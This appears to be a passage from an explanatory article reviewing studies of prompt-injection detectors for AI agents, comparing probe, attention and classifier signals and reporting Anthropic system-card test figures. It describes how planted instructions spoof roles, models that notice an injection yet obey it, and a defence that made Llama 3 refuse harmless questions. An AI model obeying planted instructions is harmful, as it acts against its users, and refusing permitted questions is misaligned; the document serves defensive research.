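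The 99% detection rate covers only attacks that worked at least once in eight attempts, which left 3,909 of 7,062 attack runs for Gemma and 6,743 for Qwen. Edelman and colleagues argue that a detector can safely ignore attacks that never succeed, but the 99% does not measure detection across all injections.

In a comparison limited to false-alarm rates below 1%, the random-token probes outperformed probes built with Ye and colleagues' recipe, even though the best version of the latter was chosen by its performance on the test itself. The random-token probes also outperformed classifiers trained on clean and injected conversations, with a wider margin over those that had seen only content-based attacks.

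Random tokens may help because the probe can then learn only from the model's internal representation of who is speaking. The alternating roles also require the probe to follow changes of speaker, which the single passages in Ye and colleagues' training data did not. Edelman and colleagues credit this change with making role probes useful as detectors.

The probes also caught attacks that imitated a user's content without imitating any markers. For Qwen, such attacks made up so much of the test that the probe could not have scored above 99% without catching them. The probes can't have learnt what a user sounds like from their training on random tokens, which have no style. Their success on these attacks therefore supports Ye and colleagues' finding that style and tags affect hidden states along overlapping directions.

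However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random tokens, because more training data may explain part of the random-token probes' advantage. Each random-token probe was trained on 86,650 documents, the probes based on Ye and colleagues' recipe on 250 passages in different tags, and the attack classifiers on 800 conversations.

By design, the probes detect only role spoofing, in which a model treats planted text as if it came from another speaker. They miss cases where the model correctly classifies a sentence as part of a web page but follows it anyway, because the sentence's actual role matches the role the model assigns it.

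### When attacks are rare

False-alarm rates below 1% matter because nearly everything an agent reads is harmless. Suppose one input in 1,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches 80% of attacks but flags 5% of harmless inputs. The table compares this detector with a much better one on 100,000 inputs.

| | 80% detection, 5% false alarms | 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, out of 100 | 80 | 99 |
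| False alarms, out of 99,900 harmless inputs | 4,995 | about 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.6% | about 50% |

More than 98% of the first detector's alarms are false. If errors were independent, an agent that reads 20 tool results per task would get at least one false alarm in 64% of harmless tasks with the first detector and in 2% with the second.

The first detector would still look good by AUROC, the usual measure. Its two rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.96 if the scores of attacks and harmless inputs follow bell curves of equal width.

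### Five signals on the same attacks

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Sarthak Gupta and Priyanka Tembey of the security company Operant AI compared a role probe with four other internal signals. For each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, they used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format. Each input contained a trusted task, such as summarising a document, followed by external content. They used judge models to check whether the reply had carried out the planted instruction.

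The task and the external content were in the same user message, so high Userness would have been correct for both. Gupta and Tembey instead measured Systemness, averaged over up to 16 tokens from the external content. Their results show whether planted text registers as system text, but don't test the mismatch rule on tool output. Averaging over sampled tokens can also miss a short command in a long document, whereas taking the maximum would catch it.

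Two of the other signals come from linear probes that read a single hidden state at the end of the input. *PIShield* (2025) introduced a probe trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an exposure probe, trained on agents' multi-step tasks to detect whether the latest tool result contains an injection, regardless of what the agent does next.

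The third alternative, from *Attention Tracker* (2024), uses attention. Each layer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and some heads shift their attention from the user's task to the planted text during an attack. For each of these heads, the focus score is

focus = *A*(task) / (*A*(task) + *A*(external content)),

where *A* is the total attention that the last token of the prompt pays to that part of the input. If a head gives 0.3 to the task and 0.1 to the content, its focus is 0.75. If an injection reverses those shares, the focus falls to 0.25. The detector averages the focus over the selected heads and subtracts the result from one, so a higher score indicates an attack.

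The last signal uses the J-lens, a method from Anthropic that translates hidden states into words the model may be about to use. A classifier then checks for words related to attacks. The signal also uses the first tokens of the reply, so in this form it can't give a warning before the model responds.

The table gives the AUROC for all attacks, for successful attacks and for failed attacks, each measured against the same harmless inputs.

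| Signal | Qwen, all | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, all | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe (Systemness) | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
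| J-lens | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

Role probes, Attention Tracker and the exposure probe detected successful attacks better than failed ones on both models, while PIShield and the J-lens detected failed ones better. The role probe's result agrees with the earlier finding that a planted command succeeds more often when its Userness is high. But even the role probe's AUROC of 0.822 is below the roughly 0.96 of the detector whose alarms were almost all false.

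Each overall figure averages the results for successful and failed attacks, weighted by the number of each, so it depends on how many attacks succeeded. On Qwen, 40% did. If all had succeeded, Attention Tracker would rank first and PIShield last. If all had failed, PIShield would rank first and the role probe last.

Gupta and Tembey also set that proportion partly by hand. They replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that had worked, 53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma. The strengthened versions all contain a similar addition that presents the planted instruction as authoritative, and they make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma. A detector that only responds to this addition would seem good at detecting successful attacks. This can't easily explain the results for Qwen, where the strengthened versions are only 7% of the successes and Attention Tracker's advantage on successful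 attacks is just as large.

### Presence, recognition and obedience

The split between the signals makes sense because whether an injection is present in the input, whether the model recognises it as suspicious, and whether the model obeys it are separate facts. A crude attack that orders the model to ignore all its rules is easy to recognise and so easy to refuse. A detector trained to tell whether an injection is present may give that attack a very high score, but give a lower score to a subtle request that the model obeys.

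Gupta and Tembey cite a study called BASIS (2026) that trained separate detectors for whether an attack is present and whether the model obeys it. The presence detector separated attacks from clean inputs perfectly in six models, with an AUROC of 1.000. Its scores predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, while a detector trained on attack outcomes reached 0.953.

Dong and colleagues studied the difference between an injected instruction being present and an agent obeying it. They trained exposure probes on AgentDojo tasks for eight open models, ranging from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The hardest test used kinds of task, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from training. The probe at each model's best layer reached an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979, although the researchers chose that layer by its score on the same test.

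They then examined 634 turns in which the probe had correctly flagged an injection shown to Qwen3-8B. Gupta and Tembey report that in 47.0% of these turns, the model's reasoning explicitly identified the risk but the model took no defensive action, and in another 30.9% the reasoning never mentioned the risk. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap. Probes also detected the signal in the base versions of two models, before any training as assistants, with scores of 0.964 and 0.945.

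This failure differs from role confusion, because in nearly half of these turns the model noticed something wrong with the text and carried on anyway. The two can occur together, though, since a model could find a command suspicious and still treat it as having a user's authority.

Dong and colleagues used the probe to trigger a defence. When the probe's score exceeded 0.5, the software inserted a short passage of reasoning against injections at the start of the model's own reasoning, and did so again on each of the next three turns. The table shows attack success on difficult AgentDojo settings and, in brackets, the share of ordinary tasks completed.

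| Defence | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% (65.6%) | 34.6% (92.4%) | 44.0% (70.6%) |
| Reminder in every tool result | 18.2% (68.0%) | 0.1% (89.0%) | 15.0% (66.3%) |
| Inserted reasoning, every turn | 3.6% (54.3%) | 0.0% (82.4%) | 7.0% (56.0%) |
| Inserted reasoning, only after an alarm | 2.9% (69.1%) | 0.0% (89.7%) | 7.0% (66.8%) |

The probe's main benefit was keeping the agents useful on ordinary tasks. Inserting the reasoning at every turn stopped about as many attacks but made the agents noticeably less useful. On Qwen3.5-27B, a simple reminder did almost as well without a probe. The defence also relies on models' tendency to act on their own reasoning, which attackers exploit by imitating that reasoning.

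### What else a detector may have learnt

A high AUROC can come from features of the test data that are unrelated to attacks. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes on 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. When the training and test examples came from the same datasets, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. When each dataset in turn was held out of training, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

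Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset was enough to give the right answer. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the model's internal features 96.6% of the time.

Fomin also measured which features the probes relied on. A feature's retention is the smallest value of *w*<sub>−i</sub> / *w* over all the datasets, where *w* is the feature's weight in the full probe and *w*<sub>−i</sub> is its weight after retraining without dataset *i*. For example, if a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 without a collection of office emails, its retention is 0.1, so its usefulness depended on that collection. By this measure, 28 to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. Standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on particular datasets did not close the gap.

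A more direct test keeps the form of an attack and removes its meaning. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a probe on a model that operates websites by looking at screenshots. Some screenshots had a banner containing a malicious instruction, and the probe separated these from clean screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998. The researchers then changed only the banner's content.

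| Banner | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC of malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe scored gibberish as highly as a malicious instruction, so it had mostly learnt to detect a banner with text in it. The 0.718 could reflect some sensitivity to meaning, but the test had only 20 examples of each banner and the researchers had written only five harmless instructions.

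Li and colleagues found that a classifier could detect instructions planted in text better than the probe by using four numbers: the step in the task, the total number of steps, the prompt's length, and its difference in length from a clean copy. The classifier's AUROC was 1.000, compared with 0.705 and 0.771 for the probe on two kinds of planted text. This method is impractical because a working detector has no clean copy for comparison. However, the result shows that adding text to only one prompt in each matched pair creates a length difference that a classifier can use without detecting an attack.

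Dong and colleagues reply that shortcuts are mainly a problem with small training sets. Their probes also fitted peculiarities of the training data when there were few examples, but the gap between training and test performance narrowed as the data grew. A probe trained on AgentDojo reached 0.965 on two other agent benchmarks. In Gupta and Tembey's test, however, exposure probes trained on AgentDojo fell to 0.836 and 0.683 on attacks in a different prompt format, which suggests transfer is still unreliable.

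The held-out tests don't fully resolve the objection either. In all of them, an attack adds an instruction to an otherwise normal tool result, so a probe could succeed by detecting any instruction in the data. *PIShield* acknowledges this limitation and warns of false alarms when the data legitimately contains instructions, as recipes and installation guides do.

Random-token probes aren't trained on attack data, so they can't learn to recognise an attack dataset. They could still react to some other oddity of the test attacks, such as an abrupt break in the text. Edelman and colleagues show one example in which replacing imitated markers with genuine ones left the pattern of readings much the same, as a role signal should. Gibberish between imitated markers, or a harmless chat log in a tool result, would be a harder test.

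The original Attention Tracker study reported that the heads it selected worked across datasets, but Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that detection on AgentDojo was close to chance for most of the five models they tested. They attribute this to long, structured tool outputs. A long output can draw attention away from a short task even when it is harmless, which lowers the focus score as an attack would. Gupta and Tembey's test may have favoured the method because every input had the same explicit division between task and content. Kawasaki and Lee used only 51 AgentDojo examples and mostly older, smaller models, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

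Models trained to resist injections can learn shortcuts too. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. After training with one such defence, Llama 3 refused the second question 90% of the time, up from 4%, apparently because attacks in the training data tended to come late in the prompt.

### Access to hidden states and probes in use

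All these detectors need a model's hidden states or attention, so only the model's provider, or someone running an open model, can use them directly. Dong and colleagues partly got around this by having Qwen3-8B read records of other models' tasks and applying Qwen3-8B's exposure probe to the hidden states this produced. The probe detected injections about as well as each model's own probe did.

A probe on a small open model can detect exposure for the agent it protects because whether the text contains an injection doesn't depend on which model reads it. This approach is less promising for role mismatch because models rely on different mixtures of content and structure cues. The small model may represent a sentence as user text while the agent represents it as tool text, or the reverse.

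Providers can read the hidden states of their own models, and Anthropic uses probes in many of its products. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes probes that inspect tool results before the model acts and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. Edelman and colleagues describe these as linear probes. The card's wording suggests that they detect injections and do not compare roles.

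The system card reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one did. All rows except the second are for models that reason before answering.

| Test and model | Without safeguards | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
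| Coding, Opus 4.8 without reasoning | 17.44% (38 of 40) | 4.11% (26 of 40) |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.41% (11 of 40) |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |

In coding, the probes cut successful attack attempts by about two thirds for Opus 5 and three quarters for Opus 4.8, but made little difference for Mythos 5. They were less effective for Opus 4.8 when the agent operated a computer through its screen. Even with the probes on, a persistent attacker succeeded in 26 of the 40 coding scenarios on Opus 4.8. These figures cover only attacks. The probes' practical value also depends on how often they flag harmless tool results.

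Anthropic's strongest setting combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past checks on both what the model reads and what it does. In tests of browser use across 129 scenarios, this setting reduced the success rate of attack attempts against Opus 5 with reasoning from 3.70% to zero. The tests did not measure the probes alone, so it is unclear how much they contributed.
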